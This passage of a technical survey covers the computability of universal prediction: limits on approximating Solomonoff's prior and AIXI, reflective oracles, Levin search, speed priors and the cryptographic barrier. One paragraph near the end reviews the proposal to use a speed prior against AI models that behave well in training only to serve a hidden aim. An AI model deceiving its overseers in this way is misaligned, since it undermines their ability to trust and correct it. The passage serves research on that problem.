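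Sterkenburg gives a short proof that no algorithm can approach $M$'s predictions from below. If one could, we could build a sequence by writing 1s until the approximation shows that $M$ gives the next 1 a probability above one half, then writing a 0 and starting again. Each run of 1s ends, because $M$'s probability for another 1 would approach one if the run continued forever. The sequence is therefore computable, yet $M$ gives the wrong bit a probability above one half infinitely often, which contradicts its convergence on computable sequences.

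For AIXI, the corresponding adversary is an environment that gives no reward while the agent does what AIXI would do, and a reward of 1 per cycle forever once it deviates. If AIXI were computable, this environment would be too, so it would have positive weight in AIXI's mixture. As the zeros accumulated, the expected reward from AIXI's usual behaviour would fall below that weight, while deviating would be worth at least that weight. AIXI would then have to deviate from its own policy, which is a contradiction.

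Ties between actions add a further difficulty, because estimates of two exactly equal values can get closer forever without showing that neither is better. An agent that accepts any action within ε of the best does not have to resolve ties. For an infinite lifetime, the original definition also counts only rewards from futures that never break off. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and ends the environment, while another gives 0.01 and the environment continues without further reward. The reward of 1 has no value under that definition, so the agent takes the 0.01. Leike and Hutter's revised definition counts every reward received, which corrects the choice and also makes the near-optimal agent limit-computable. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds exploration to this kind of agent, producing a limit-computable agent whose shortfall from the best value still achievable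 goes to zero on average over time.

Leike and Hutter hold that an ideal must at least be limit-computable to guide practical work. But anyone who uses a limit-computable predictor must eventually stop the computation. Sterkenburg points out that if a program decides when to stop, the result is a computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies to it again. Admitting limit-computable predictors as rivals does not help either, because Hutter repeats the diagonal construction with a halting oracle and shows that no limit-computable predictor dominates all limit-computable probability distributions.

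### A limit-computable mixture of computable measures

Sterkenburg asks why one should prefer $M$ to a Bayesian mixture of all computable measures if a universal predictor need not be computable. A measure is a semimeasure with no shortfall. Hutter and Andrej Muchnik had conjectured that such a mixture is not limit-computable, but a construction from August 2026 shows that one can be.

No algorithm can list all the computable measures and nothing else, so the construction turns every machine into a measure, in stages. It treats each of a machine's outputs as a constraint that the probability of a given string lies in a given interval, with narrower intervals as the precision increases. At stage $t$ it runs the machine for up to $t$ steps and accepts the constraints in order, for as long as some measure satisfies them all. For example, a machine might output an interval of 0.5 to 0.625 for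 the probability that the first bit is 0, then 0.125 to 0.25 for the probability that it is 1. Probabilities in these intervals cannot add up to 1, so the construction rejects the second constraint and ignores the machine's later output. A fixed rule then selects one measure that satisfies the accepted constraints, by giving as much probability as possible to the alphabetically earliest strings.

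If the machine computes a measure, the intervals converge to that measure as $t$ grows. If it does not, it eventually outputs contradictory claims or fails to finish an answer. The construction then accepts only finitely many claims, and the selected measure stops changing. That final measure is also computable, because a program can contain the finite list of claims. Every machine therefore ends up with a computable measure, and all computable measures are included. The mixture is only limit-computable because no algorithm can determine when a machine's measure has settled.

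The $i$th measure can have weight $1/(i(i+1))$, since these weights sum to 1. The mixture's regret against the millionth measure is then at most about 40 bits. Unlike $M$, the mixture loses no probability to outputs that break off. For an agent built on an interactive version of the mixture, the two definitions of value for an infinite lifetime would agree.

However, an algorithm can no longer approximate the prior from below. The mixture also does not dominate $M$, and its regret against $M$ is unbounded on some sequences. Solomonoff's rescaling of $M$ is also a limit-computable measure, and it does dominate $M$. The new mixture's remaining advantage over this rescaling is that it averages only proper measures, so its hypotheses are easier to interpret.

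### Limits on computable inductive logic

Putnam also wanted an inductive logic to cover a language rich enough for science, which must include at least arithmetic. In *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) ask how close to computable the probabilities of sentences in such a language can be. They begin with Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir's 1982 framework, which gives probability 1 to every truth of arithmetic and leaves uncertainty only about empirical matters. No formula of arithmetic can define these probabilities, because it would also define arithmetical truth, which Alfred Tarski proved impossible. The probabilities therefore lie above every level of the arithmetical hierarchy.

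The paper traces the problem to a natural rule about infinity, which sets the probability that some number has a property to the limit, as $n$ grows, of the probability that at least one of the first $n$ numbers has it. Suppose no number has the property, and the axioms prove this for each number separately but not for all numbers at once. The rule then gives probability 1 to the unproved statement that no number has the property. Applying the rule to more and more complex sentences gives probability 1 to every truth of arithmetic.

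Without this rule, an agent needs to be certain only of what the axioms prove, and limit-computable probabilities exist. An algorithm can go through all sentences in order and accept each one unless the axioms and the sentences already accepted refute it. If it later finds a refutation of a sentence it accepted, it rejects that sentence and reconsiders the ones after it. It revises its decision about each sentence only finitely many times. A weighted average of several such lists of accepted sentences, built from different empirical assumptions, can learn from evidence.

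Mercier and colleagues prove that the probabilities cannot be approximated from below or from above. An approximation from below would eventually show that each positive probability is positive, which is enough for the argument from Rosser's theorem to apply again. An approximation from above to a sentence's probability gives one from below for its negation. They regard limit-computable probabilities as useless to finite reasoners, because no stage of the computation shows how large the remaining error is. They suggest exploring weaker requirements, such as that an agent that has learned $A$ and that $A$ implies $B$ should be able to conclude $B$.

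### Oracles that answer at random

The diagonal argument also prevents AIXI from reasoning properly about a copy of itself. AIXI's hypotheses include only environments that an algorithm can approximate from below. AIXI is harder to compute than those environments, so its hypotheses exclude any environment that contains another AIXI. Game theorists say that a player's beliefs have a grain of truth if they give positive probability to the other players' actual policies. Kalai and Lehrer proved in 1993 that in infinitely repeated games, players who respond optimally to such beliefs come close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player gains by changing policy alone.

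A small class of policies can contain the best response to any beliefs about the policies in it. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. The class contains every policy that cooperates until a set time, or until the opponent defects, and defects from then on. The best response to any beliefs about these policies is a policy of the same kind. If the class also includes tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best response may lie outside the class.

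For a class that includes all computable policies, they use reflective oracles, which Fallenstein and colleagues introduced in 2015. A query is a question about whether a given machine, on a given input, outputs 1 with probability greater than a given number $p$. The machine may itself query the oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the probability of a 1 is above $p$ and no if the probability of a 0 is above $1-p$. It may answer at random in the remaining cases, which arise when the probability of a 1 is exactly $p$ or when the machine might never answer.

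Suppose a machine queries an oracle about whether the machine outputs 1 with probability greater than one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability $q$, the machine outputs 1 with probability $1-q$. The oracle should therefore always answer yes if $q<\tfrac12$ and always answer no if $q>\tfrac12$, so only $q=\tfrac12$ is consistent. Putnam's adversary then behaves like a fair coin. A predictor that gives it even odds loses one bit per symbol, but no other predictor has a lower expected loss.

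Leike and colleagues prove that some reflective oracle is limit-computable. Their algorithm searches through partial oracles, which answer only the first $k$ queries, to limited precision. It runs each machine for at most $k$ steps, so it can check in finite time whether a partial oracle is consistent so far, and it backtracks when a line of extensions fails. A reflective oracle cannot serve as a halting oracle. If it could, a machine could use it to compute the oracle's answer about that machine and then reliably do the opposite.

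Machines with a reflective oracle can carry out all computable policies, as well as the optimal responses to beliefs about all the policies such machines can carry out. This solves the grain of truth problem. In an unknown environment, optimal Bayesian agents can still fail to reach equilibrium because they may avoid necessary exploration. Agents that repeatedly draw one hypothesis at random from their current beliefs, and act on it for a while, converge to an approximate equilibrium. These results all assume that every player uses the same oracle, which *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) calls hard to justify. Different reflective oracles can settle the critical cases differently, and some are not limit-computable.

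### Agents that predict themselves

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* goes further by removing the division between agent and environment. Its hypotheses are universes, programs that print a single history of actions and percepts, so the agent predicts its own actions as well as its percepts. $M$ can fail at these joint predictions. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) consider an environment whose reward repeats the agent's last action. For some sequences of actions, $M$ never reliably predicts the reward. Those sequences are not computable, however, and it is unknown whether an agent that uses $M$ would ever produce them.

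The 2025 framework therefore gives its machines an oracle for the predictor itself. A query asks whether the universal mixture assigns the next bit a probability above a given threshold, and the mixture includes machines that can make the same kind of query. This circular definition provably has a consistent solution. If a machine might never answer, a reflective oracle may assign the probability of that happening to either output, but this oracle leaves it out, as $M$ does. The tradeoff is that all agents must share one prior and can make only a bounded number of queries per action, so they can plan only a finite number of steps ahead.

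An agent that predicts its own behaviour also treats similar agents differently. If its program takes 1,000 bits to describe, adding an unrelated agent to the universe might take another 1,000 bits, while adding a copy takes only a few. The prior therefore favours universes in which agents resemble each other, so an agent's own choice becomes evidence about what the others will choose. In a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, such an agent cooperates because it expects the copy to do the same. It would defect if it treated the copy's choice as independent of its own.

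Wyeth and Hutter favour the version of AIXI with a reflective oracle because it belongs to the same level of computability as its own hypotheses and has a randomised algorithm that approaches it in the limit. They also say its main limitation is that it is computationally unbounded. Even for ten queries, with answers in steps of 1/1,024, there are about $10^{30}$ possible partial oracles to search, and there is no way to tell from the search when an answer is final. None of this work counts as computation by the agent. It can query the oracle about a program that computes the remote digit of π and get the right answer in one step, so, like AIXI, it has no use for a calculator.

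## Sharing time among programs: Levin search and speed priors

A predictor that stops every program at a fixed time limit needs that limit set in advance. In 1973 Leonid Levin published a search method that needs no such limit. It runs all programs, and a program's share of the computer's time halves with each extra bit of its length. Jürgen Schmidhuber later turned this method into a speed prior, which gives less weight to longer programs and to programs that run longer. Unlike the universal distribution $M$, speed priors are computable.

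### Levin search

Levin's method applies to problems whose solutions are quick to check. Finding the two prime factors of a 600-digit number may take a very long time, but multiplying two candidates and comparing the product with the number is quick. In general, the task is to find some $y$ with $g(y)=x$, given a target $x$ and a function $g$ that is quick to compute.

The search runs in phases $i=1,2,3,\ldots$ In phase $i$, it runs each program $p$ of at most $i$ bits from the beginning for $2^{i-\ell(p)}$ steps, including the time to check the output, and stops at the first output that passes. Each new phase doubles the number of steps for every program already included and adds programs one bit longer, which get one step each. If no program is the beginning of another, a sequence of random bits can start with at most one of them. Since it starts with $p$ with probability $2^{-\ell(p)}$,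 these probabilities add up to at most 1, so phase $i$ takes at most $2^i$ steps.

Suppose a 2-bit program solves the problem in 1,000 steps and a 5-bit program solves it in 12. The longer program receives 16 steps in phase 9, which is enough. The shorter one would need phase 12, where its allowance reaches 1,024. The search therefore ends in phase 9, after at most $2+4+\cdots+512=1{,}022$ steps. In general, a program that needs $t$ steps succeeds in the first phase numbered at least $\ell(p)+\log_2 t$, and the total time is less than

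$$4\cdot 2^{\ell(p)}\cdot t.$$

Restarting the programs in each phase at most doubles the cost, because all the earlier phases together take less time than the last one.

The bound holds for every program that solves the problem, including ones nobody has thought of. If some program solves problems of size $k$ in $k^3$ steps, Levin search also takes time proportional to $k^3$. As Schmidhuber notes in *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*, the constant factor may be huge but does not depend on $k$. For a program of 1,000 bits, about 125 characters of text, this factor exceeds $10^{301}$.

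A guarantee that ignores constant factors can't distinguish good search methods from bad ones. A cruder scheme than Levin search runs the first program on a list at every second step, the second program at every second remaining step, and so on. It slows the thousandth program by a factor of $2^{1000}$, although 1,000 takes only about ten bits to write. Yet Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, points out that Levin search is a program on the list. The crude scheme runs it at a fixed fraction of full speed, so the scheme is slower than Levin search by at most a constant factor. Levin (2022), in *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem*, stresses that the concept of optimal search ignores constant factors completely. He asks whether every algorithm for the hardest search problems can be made ten times faster on infinitely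 many inputs.

Restricted versions have had some practical success. Schmidhuber's *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* describes a randomised relative of Levin search that looked for programs in a small assembler-like language, with a cap on running time. From a few training examples, it found programs that set the weights of a neural network. On several toy problems, these networks handled unseen cases far better than networks trained by traditional methods.

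### Levin complexity

The number that decides when Levin search finds a string has a name of its own, Levin complexity:

$$Kt(x)=\min_p\,\bigl[\ell(p)+\log_2 t(p,x)\bigr],$$

where $t(p,x)$ is the number of steps $p$ takes to print $x$. Doubling the running time costs as much as adding one bit to the program. A string of a million ones has a $Kt$ of about 20 bits plus the length of a short loop, since printing it takes about $2^{20}$ steps. Any string of $n$ bits has a $Kt$ of at most about $n+\log_2 n$, because a program can contain the string and copy it out. Most strings have little better: *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) notes that a random $n$-bit string has a $Kt$ of at least $n-\log_2 n$ with probability approaching 1.

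One can also define the $Kt$ of a solution given a problem by letting the program read the problem first. Levin's search tries candidate solutions in order of this conditional $Kt$ rather than length. Conditional $Kt$ measures how hard a single problem is, whereas standard complexity theory applies only to infinite families of problems.

Kolmogorov complexity $K$ is uncomputable, but $Kt$ is computable, since running the phases up to about $n+\log_2 n$ finds the best program for an $n$-bit string. This search takes exponential time, but nobody has proved that $Kt$ can't be computed in polynomial time. Goldberg, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetry and Complexity of Nondeterministic Computations*, call this a longstanding open problem. They prove an exponential lower bound for a variant of $Kt$ whose programs may make guesses, provided every guess leads to either the right string or a report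 of failure.

Under $K$, the information that $x$ contains about $y$ equals the information that $y$ contains about $x$, up to a logarithmic term. Ronneburger proved in 2004 that $Kt$, which also counts time, lacks this symmetry. Factoring suggests why. Computing the product of two large random primes takes one multiplication. The product also determines the primes, but recovering them adds the logarithm of the factoring time to $Kt$, and this term is large if factoring is as slow as it seems.

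### Hutter's fastest algorithm

Levin search needs a quick check because most of the programs it runs compute something irrelevant. Hutter replaced the check with a proof. His algorithm starts from a specification of the problem, such as a slow program that solves it, and runs three processes side by side:

- With 10 percent of the time, it goes through all proofs in a formal system. Whenever a proof establishes that some program $p$ meets the specification within a time bound $t_p$, it adds both to a list.
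- With another 10 percent, it calculates the listed time bounds for the actual input $x$, giving more time to shorter entries, and records the lowest bound so far.
- With the remaining 80 percent, it runs the program with the lowest bound for 1 step, then 2, 4, 8 and so on, changing to a better program at the start of a round if one has turned up.

For every program $p$ with such a proof, the total time is at most

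$$5\,t_p(x)+d_p\cdot \mathrm{time}_{t_p}(x)+c_p,$$

where $\mathrm{time}_{t_p}(x)$ is the time needed to calculate the bound itself. The numbers $c_p$ and $d_p$ depend on the program but not on the input.

Hutter's example is multiplying two $n\times n$ matrices, for which he knew of no fast way to check the answer. The school method takes about $2n^3$ steps, and Volker Strassen's method takes a multiple of $n^{2.81}$. If there is a program that provably needs only $n^2\log n$ steps, Hutter's algorithm takes at most about five times as long as that program on large enough matrices, even if nobody ever finds it.

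The exponential factor is now in $c_p$ and $d_p$ instead of the multiplier. Hutter estimates $c_p$ as $40\cdot2^{m+1}$ times a multiple of $m^2$, where $m$ is the length of the proof in bits. With a proof of only 1,000 bits, the guarantee allows more than $10^{300}$ steps before the algorithm starts the right program. Since the proof search doesn't depend on the input, a machine that solves the same problem repeatedly can run the search once and keep the results.

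The constant $d_p$ is $40\cdot2^{\ell(p)+\ell(t_p)}$. It matters little on large inputs when the time bound is a simple formula such as $2n^3$, which is quick to calculate. Many approximation methods have no good formula for their running time. The bound can then be the running time itself, found by running the program and counting its steps, but the slowdown factor becomes $5+d_p$ and the advantage over Levin search disappears. *The New AI* compares the two methods and concludes that additive constants are generally preferable to multiplicative ones, but that either can make universal search infeasible.

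Manuel Blum proved that some problems have no fastest program, because for every program that solves them there is a much faster one. Hutter's algorithm avoids this result only because it ignores programs without a correctness proof. The formal system also cannot prove that Hutter's algorithm is correct, since that would amount to proving the system's own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

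A surprising corollary is that, for large enough inputs, a fast program never has to be much longer than the shortest one. If we start Hutter's algorithm from the shortest program that provably meets the specification, the combination is only a fixed number of bits longer than that program and has the same guarantee of speed. But the constants are so large that the inputs would have to be far larger than any data a predictor will receive, so a prior for actual data still has to weigh length against speed.

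### Two speed priors

Schmidhuber's FAST is Levin search without the check for a solution. In phase $i$, it runs each program of up to $i$ bits for its time allowance and writes down the output. It produces every computable string as early as the string's fastest program permits, up to a constant factor. Schmidhuber postulated that all strings FAST cannot produce within $t$ steps should together have a prior probability inversely proportional to $t$. Each phase takes about twice as long as the one before, so phase $i$ gets weight $2^{-i}$. Within a phase, each program $p$ that prints $x$ contributes $2^{-\ell(p)}$, as it does in $M$.

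A program first prints $x$ in the phase numbered about $\ell(p)+\log_2 t(p,x)$, whose weight is about $2^{-\ell(p)}/t(p,x)$. Multiplying this by the program's own $2^{-\ell(p)}$ makes length count twice. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, therefore write Schmidhuber's prior, up to a constant factor, as the first of these sums, and propose the second as an alternative:

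$$S_{\mathrm{Fast}}(x)\;\propto\;\sum_{p\to x}\frac{2^{-2\ell(p)}}{t(p,x)},\qquad\qquad S_{Kt}(x)=\sum_{p\to x}\frac{2^{-\ell(p)}}{t(p,x)}.$$

Here $p\to x$ means that $p$ prints an output beginning with $x$. Both priors are semimeasures.

Suppose two programs print the data seen so far. Program A is 20 bits long and takes $2^{40}$ steps, and program B is 30 bits long and takes $2^{10}$.

| Prior | Weight of A | Weight of B | Heavier program |
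|---|---|---|---|
| $M$ | $2^{-20}$ | $2^{-30}$ | A, by $2^{10}$ |
| $S_{Kt}$ | $2^{-60}$ | $2^{-40}$ | B, by $2^{20}$ |
| $S_{\mathrm{Fast}}$ | $2^{-80}$ | $2^{-70}$ | B, by $2^{10}$ |

If the programs disagree about the next bit and no others fit, $M$ gives odds of about 1,000 to 1 for A's prediction, while $S_{Kt}$ gives about a million to 1 for B's. A program can make up for one extra bit by running twice as fast under $S_{Kt}$, but it has to run four times as fast under $S_{\mathrm{Fast}}$. Despite its name, Schmidhuber's $S_{\mathrm{Fast}}$ therefore favours short, slow programs more than $S_{Kt}$ does.

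The running time in these formulas is the time to print all of $x$, so the weights change as data arrive, even among programs that have made no mistakes. If two programs of equal length print the first $n$ symbols in $n^2$ and $n^3$ steps, the faster one has a thousand times the weight of the other after a thousand symbols. Schmidhuber proved for his prior, and Filan and colleagues for theirs, that if some program prints the data within a given time, the contribution of programs slower by an ever-growing factor tends to zero.

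Both priors also limit the total probability of strings that are slow to compute. The proof for $S_{Kt}$ takes a few lines. Consider all strings that no program prints within $t$ steps, and drop any string that extends another one on the list. This loses nothing, because the extensions of a string have at most the probability of the string itself. Every program that prints a remaining string takes more than $t$ steps, so

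$$\sum_x S_{Kt}(x)=\sum_x\sum_{p\to x}\frac{2^{-\ell(p)}}{t(p,x)}\;\le\;\frac1t\sum_x\sum_{p\to x}2^{-\ell(p)}\;\le\;\frac1t.$$

The last step holds because no remaining program is the beginning of another. Random input can therefore start with at most one of these programs, so their probabilities $2^{-\ell(p)}$ add up to at most 1. Strings that need more than a trillion steps together receive at most a trillionth of the prior. No such limit holds for $M$, which ignores running time.

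### How well the speed priors predict

If an $\ell$-bit program computes a sequence in $t$ steps, then by definition $S_{Kt}$ gives the sequence a probability of at least $2^{-\ell}/t$, so the total log loss is at most $\ell+\log_2 t$ bits. For example, a 1,000-bit program that takes $n^3$ steps for $n$ symbols needs about $2^{60}$ steps for a million symbols. The loss on that sequence is at most 1,000 bits for $M$, 1,060 for $S_{Kt}$, and about 2,060 for Schmidhuber's prior, in which length counts twice. Every wrong guess adds at least one bit of log loss, so these bounds also limit the number of wrong guesses.

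The main theorem of Filan and colleagues extends the result for $S_{Kt}$ to random data. It covers every measure $\mu$ that is estimable in polynomial time, meaning that a polynomial-time program computes a semimeasure that agrees with $\mu$ up to a constant factor. A coin whose bias is a simple fraction qualifies. Let each guess incur a loss between 0 and 1, and let $L_n^{\mu}$ be the expected total loss over $n$ symbols of a predictor that knows $\mu$. The predictor based on $S_{Kt}$ then satisfies

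$$L_n^{S_{Kt}}-L_n^{\mu}\;\le\;2D_n+2\sqrt{L_n^{\mu}\,D_n},\qquad D_n=O(\log n).$$

If the informed predictor makes 100,000 errors in a million symbols and $D_n$ is 100, the other predictor makes at most about 6,500 more. For Solomonoff's predictor, the corresponding $D_n$ stays below a constant, so counting time adds a logarithmic term. No one has to choose a polynomial in advance, although the constants depend on $\mu$.

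The proof turns $\mu$ into a decompression program. It assigns each string an interval between 0 and 1 whose width is the string's estimated probability, and a binary fraction that identifies the interval serves as the compressed string. A string of probability $\mu(x)$ needs about $-\log_2\mu(x)$ bits, plus the fixed length of the decompressor, which runs in polynomial time. This gives $S_{Kt}(x)\ge\mu(x)/f(n)$ for some polynomial $f$, whose logarithm grows only like $\log n$.

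The same argument gives Schmidhuber's prior a lower bound of only $\mu(x)^2/f(n)$. On 1,000 tosses of a fair coin, $\mu$ loses 1,000 bits, and under this bound Schmidhuber's prior could lose more than 2,000. Its regret could therefore grow in proportion to the length of the data, which makes the loss bound trivial. The real loss may be smaller, and a large log loss need not mean bad guesses. If the prior did behave like $\mu^2$, it would turn odds of 9 to 1 into odds of 81 to 1, which are overconfident but favour the same symbol. Filan and colleagues suspect that their theorem is false for Schmidhuber's prior on random data, but left the question open.

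### What the speed priors cost to compute

One can approximate either prior by running FAST up to some phase $k$ and adding up the contributions found. The number of steps needed depends on how much the later phases could still add. For $S_{\mathrm{Fast}}$, they can add at most $2^{-k}$, since phase $i$ has weight $2^{-i}$. Running ten phases leaves a remainder below a thousandth and takes about 18,000 steps if every string of up to ten bits counts as a program.

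For $S_{Kt}$ the remainder shrinks far more slowly. A program that has not printed $x$ by phase $k$ has more than $k/2$ bits or takes more than $2^{k/2}$ steps. Reading a bit takes a step, so in both cases the program runs for more than $k/2$ steps, and these programs together contribute at most $2/k$. Guaranteeing a remainder below a thousandth with this bound takes about 2,000 phases and more than $10^{600}$ steps.

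A good approximation needs a remainder that is small compared with the prior probability of $x$. For an arbitrary string of $n$ bits, this probability can be around $2^{-2n}$ under $S_{\mathrm{Fast}}$ and $2^{-n}$ under $S_{Kt}$, apart from polynomial factors. The number of phases is then about $2n$ for the former and grows like $2^n$ for the latter. If some program prints the sequence in polynomial time, the probabilities shrink only polynomially and fewer phases are enough. Filan and colleagues obtain these costs for approximations to within any fixed percentage:

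| | $S_{\mathrm{Fast}}$ | $S_{Kt}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Any string of $n$ bits | exponential time | doubly exponential time |
| Along a sequence computable in polynomial time | polynomial time | exponential time |
| Polynomial time for all strings | impossible | impossible |

Prediction also requires the probability of the wrong continuation. This is smaller than the probability of the right one by at most a polynomial factor, because a program can print the first $n$ symbols and then the other bit, using only about $2\log_2 n$ extra bits to store $n$. The computation time for $S_{\mathrm{Fast}}$ therefore stays polynomial.

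The number of steps is polynomial only if the program's length is held fixed. If the sequence has a program of $\ell$ bits, the number of steps contains the factor $2^{2\ell}$, the square of the factor in Levin search. For a 1,000-bit program, this factor is again about $10^{600}$.

The impossibility results come from the diagonal argument. If a polynomial-time program could approximate $S_{Kt}$, its adversarial sequence would also be computable in polynomial time. A predictor based on the approximation errs at every step of that sequence, but the loss bound allows only logarithmically many errors. The bound for deterministic sequences gives the same contradiction for $S_{\mathrm{Fast}}$. These lower bounds exclude only polynomial time, while the upper bounds are exponential and doubly exponential. Filan and colleagues did not close this gap.

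Neither prior is clearly better. $S_{Kt}$ has the stronger prediction theorem, but its known algorithm takes exponential time even on the easiest sequences. $S_{\mathrm{Fast}}$ is faster to compute on exactly the deterministic sequences that it provably predicts, but real data usually contain noise.

### Later work

Applications have had to truncate the priors. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) defines a speed prior for programs of a fixed length. This restriction lets a finite computation evaluate the prior, but it removes any guarantee that the result approaches the full prior.

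In *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) ask when it is worth computing longer to look for a shorter description of the data. They plot the length of the shortest program that prints the data within $r$ steps, as $r$ increases. If A and B from the example above are the only short programs for the data, the curve is at 30 bits from $r=2^{10}$ and drops to 20 bits at $r=2^{40}$. Someone who has found only the 30-bit program has to guess whether computing longer will turn up a shorter one.

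Herrmann and Schmidhuber prove that the expected further progress falls exponentially with the gap since the last drop, and experiments with three simple universal computing systems support the trend. Expected progress is considerably greater under the universal distribution than under a prior based on string length alone, while under the speed prior the probability of further breakthroughs is close to zero. The speed prior gives almost no weight to a program like A, which is shorter but very slow.

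Speed priors also appear in the debate about AI models that behave well in training only because it serves some other aim. *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* (2022) reviews the proposal to penalise computation during training, on the theory that planning a deception takes extra steps. The main objection, which resembles Hutter's remark about the crude search scheme, is that with enough different tasks, the fastest solver may be one that searches for other programs. If it searches for simple ones, the penalty on time turns back into a preference for simplicity. According to the review, most of these arguments lack formal proofs.

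### Should we expect nature to favour fast programs?

In the Serious Science lecture *Speed Prior*, Schmidhuber observes that most of the data on a computer took microseconds to generate, some took hours, and very little took days. He extends this to the universe by supposing that its whole history is the output of a program. If something with limited resources computes all possible universes in the most efficient way, he thinks observers should expect to live in one that is quick to compute.

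Schmidhuber draws unusual predictions from this. Apparently random events such as neutron decay would come from a pseudorandom generator, a short and fast program whose output only looks random. Large-scale universal quantum computing would not work well, because it would require too much computation. The probability that the universe will last $2^n$ times longer than it has so far would be at most $2^{-n}$, unless its early history was harder to compute than the rest.

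The first prediction is hard to refute, because the output of a short program can look random, as the second billion binary digits of π do. Schmidhuber also concedes that there is no known limit on how long a search for nature's generator might take. The prediction about quantum computers is easier to test, since a large working machine would count against it. The argument also assumes that whatever computes the universe has to economise on computation, and the everyday example of computer files is weak evidence for this.

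*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* takes the opposite approach and favours short programs with unlimited running time. It aims for the best prediction possible from the available information, so a very long search should count if a short program can carry it out. It suggests that with infinite computation, perhaps even Plato could have discovered the transformer, the neural network design behind current language models. The paper leaves the trade-off between computing time and data outside its scope.

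It also offers a reason why nature should favour simple functions. Molecules can arrange themselves into small computing devices, so functions with small circuits arise more often than others. But this example does not separate short programs from fast ones. A small circuit is also fast, because each gate works only once per input.

Who is right makes little difference to the accuracy of prediction, because $S_{Kt}$ depends on running time only through its logarithm. If the data come from a program that takes $10^{100}$ steps, the log loss of $S_{Kt}$ exceeds the program's length by at most 332 bits, which is small compared with most data sets. Dividing a weight by the running time can only lower it, so $S_{Kt}(x)$ never exceeds $M(x)$, and the total log loss of $M$ is never greater than that of $S_{Kt}$, even if all the data come from fast programs. If $S_{Kt}$ is rescaled so that its predictions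 add up to 1, its loss could be lower than that of $M$, but by no more than a constant, because the rescaled prior is computable and $M$ dominates it.

The answer matters much more for the amount of computation needed. An approximation that stops after phase $k$ leaves out every program with $\ell(p)+\log_2 t$ above $k$. If the data come from a fast program, the approximation can find it and stop early. If the only good explanation takes $10^{100}$ steps, the search must run at least that long to find it, whatever its prior weight.

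## Universal prediction in polynomial time and the cryptographic barrier

Drawing samples from a distribution can be much easier than calculating its probabilities. The difference appears to be enormous for a time-limited version of the universal distribution $M$. A computer can sample from this version in polynomial time, but a polynomial-time algorithm for calculating its probabilities, or for using it to continue a given sequence, would break most modern cryptography. That cryptography depends on one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert on typical outputs. Nobody has proved that such functions exist. A proof would show that P does not equal NP, because if P equalled NP, a fast algorithm could invert every function that is easy to compute.

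### Sampling under a time limit

The time-bounded complexity $K^t(x)$ is the length of the shortest program that prints $x$ within $t$ steps. Herrmann and Schmidhuber plotted this quantity against $t$. Levin complexity adds a term for running time, whereas $K^t$ fixes the time limit in advance.

Russell Impagliazzo and Leonid Levin defined the matching universal distribution, $Q^t$, in 1990. To draw a sample, one tosses $t$ coins, gives the results to the universal machine as its input, and takes whatever it prints within $t$ steps. $Q^t(x)$ is the fraction of the $2^t$ possible inputs that lead to $x$. The argument for the dominance of $M$ carries over. If an $s$-bit program samples from a distribution $D$ within $t$ steps, then, as *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* explains,

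$$Q^{t'}(x)\;\ge\;2^{-O(s)}\,D(x)$$

for a limit $t'$ that is polynomial in $t$. The regret of $Q^{t'}$ against $D$ is therefore at most a constant multiple of $s$, however long the data.

This does not conflict with Putnam's diagonal argument, because a program that samples from $Q^t$ does not by itself make predictions. A prediction is a ratio of two probabilities, and calculating these probabilities directly takes $2^t$ runs of the machine. Estimating them from samples works only for common strings, because a string of probability $2^{-300}$ turns up about once in $2^{300}$ samples.

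### A million bits from a 128-bit seed

A pseudorandom generator is a fast program that stretches a short random seed into a long string that no polynomial-time test can distinguish from coin tosses. Such generators exist if and only if one-way functions exist. Suppose a generator has 200 bits of code and stretches a 128-bit seed into a million bits. Then a program of about 328 bits, containing the code and the seed, prints the whole string.

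By the regret bound, $M$ loses at most about 328 bits on this string. It can do little better than guess during the first few hundred symbols, but those symbols rule out nearly every wrong seed, so $M$ then predicts almost all the remaining 999,000 or so with near certainty. The speed prior $S_{Kt}$ does almost as well, since a running time of $2^{30}$ steps would add only 30 bits to its loss.

Andrew Yao proved in 1982 that a generator's output passes every polynomial-time test exactly when no polynomial-time predictor can guess its next bit noticeably better than chance. A feasible predictor therefore cannot do noticeably better than giving each bit probability one half, and for nearly every seed its total loss is close to a million bits. Trying all of the roughly $3\times10^{38}$ seeds would work, but at a trillion per second it would take around $10^{19}$ years. The definition requires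 a polynomial-time predictor's advantage to shrink faster than any fixed power of $1/k$ as the seed length $k$ grows, so it guarantees nothing about 128-bit seeds in particular.

The generator makes every polynomial-time predictor fail, including those that run much longer than it does, whereas Putnam's sequence is built against a single predictor. The predictor that starts one new program from a list at each symbol would reach a 328-bit program only after roughly $2^{328}$ symbols.

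### What a feasible universal predictor could invert

If we could continue a given sequence by sampling from $Q^t$, we could invert any candidate one-way function $f$. Consider a program that repeatedly picks a random input $x$ and prints $f(x)$ followed by $x$. Suppose the regret of $Q^t$ against this process is at most 100 bits, which over 1,000 pairs averages to at most 0.1 bits per pair. After printing $f(x)$, the process always prints an input that $f$ maps to that value. Given the same history, $Q^t$ must therefore produce such an input with an average probability of at least $2^{-0.1}$, or about 93 percent.

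To invert $f$ at a value $y$, an attacker can generate a random number of earlier pairs, append $y$, and sample a continuation. Computing $f$ on the result shows whether the attack worked.

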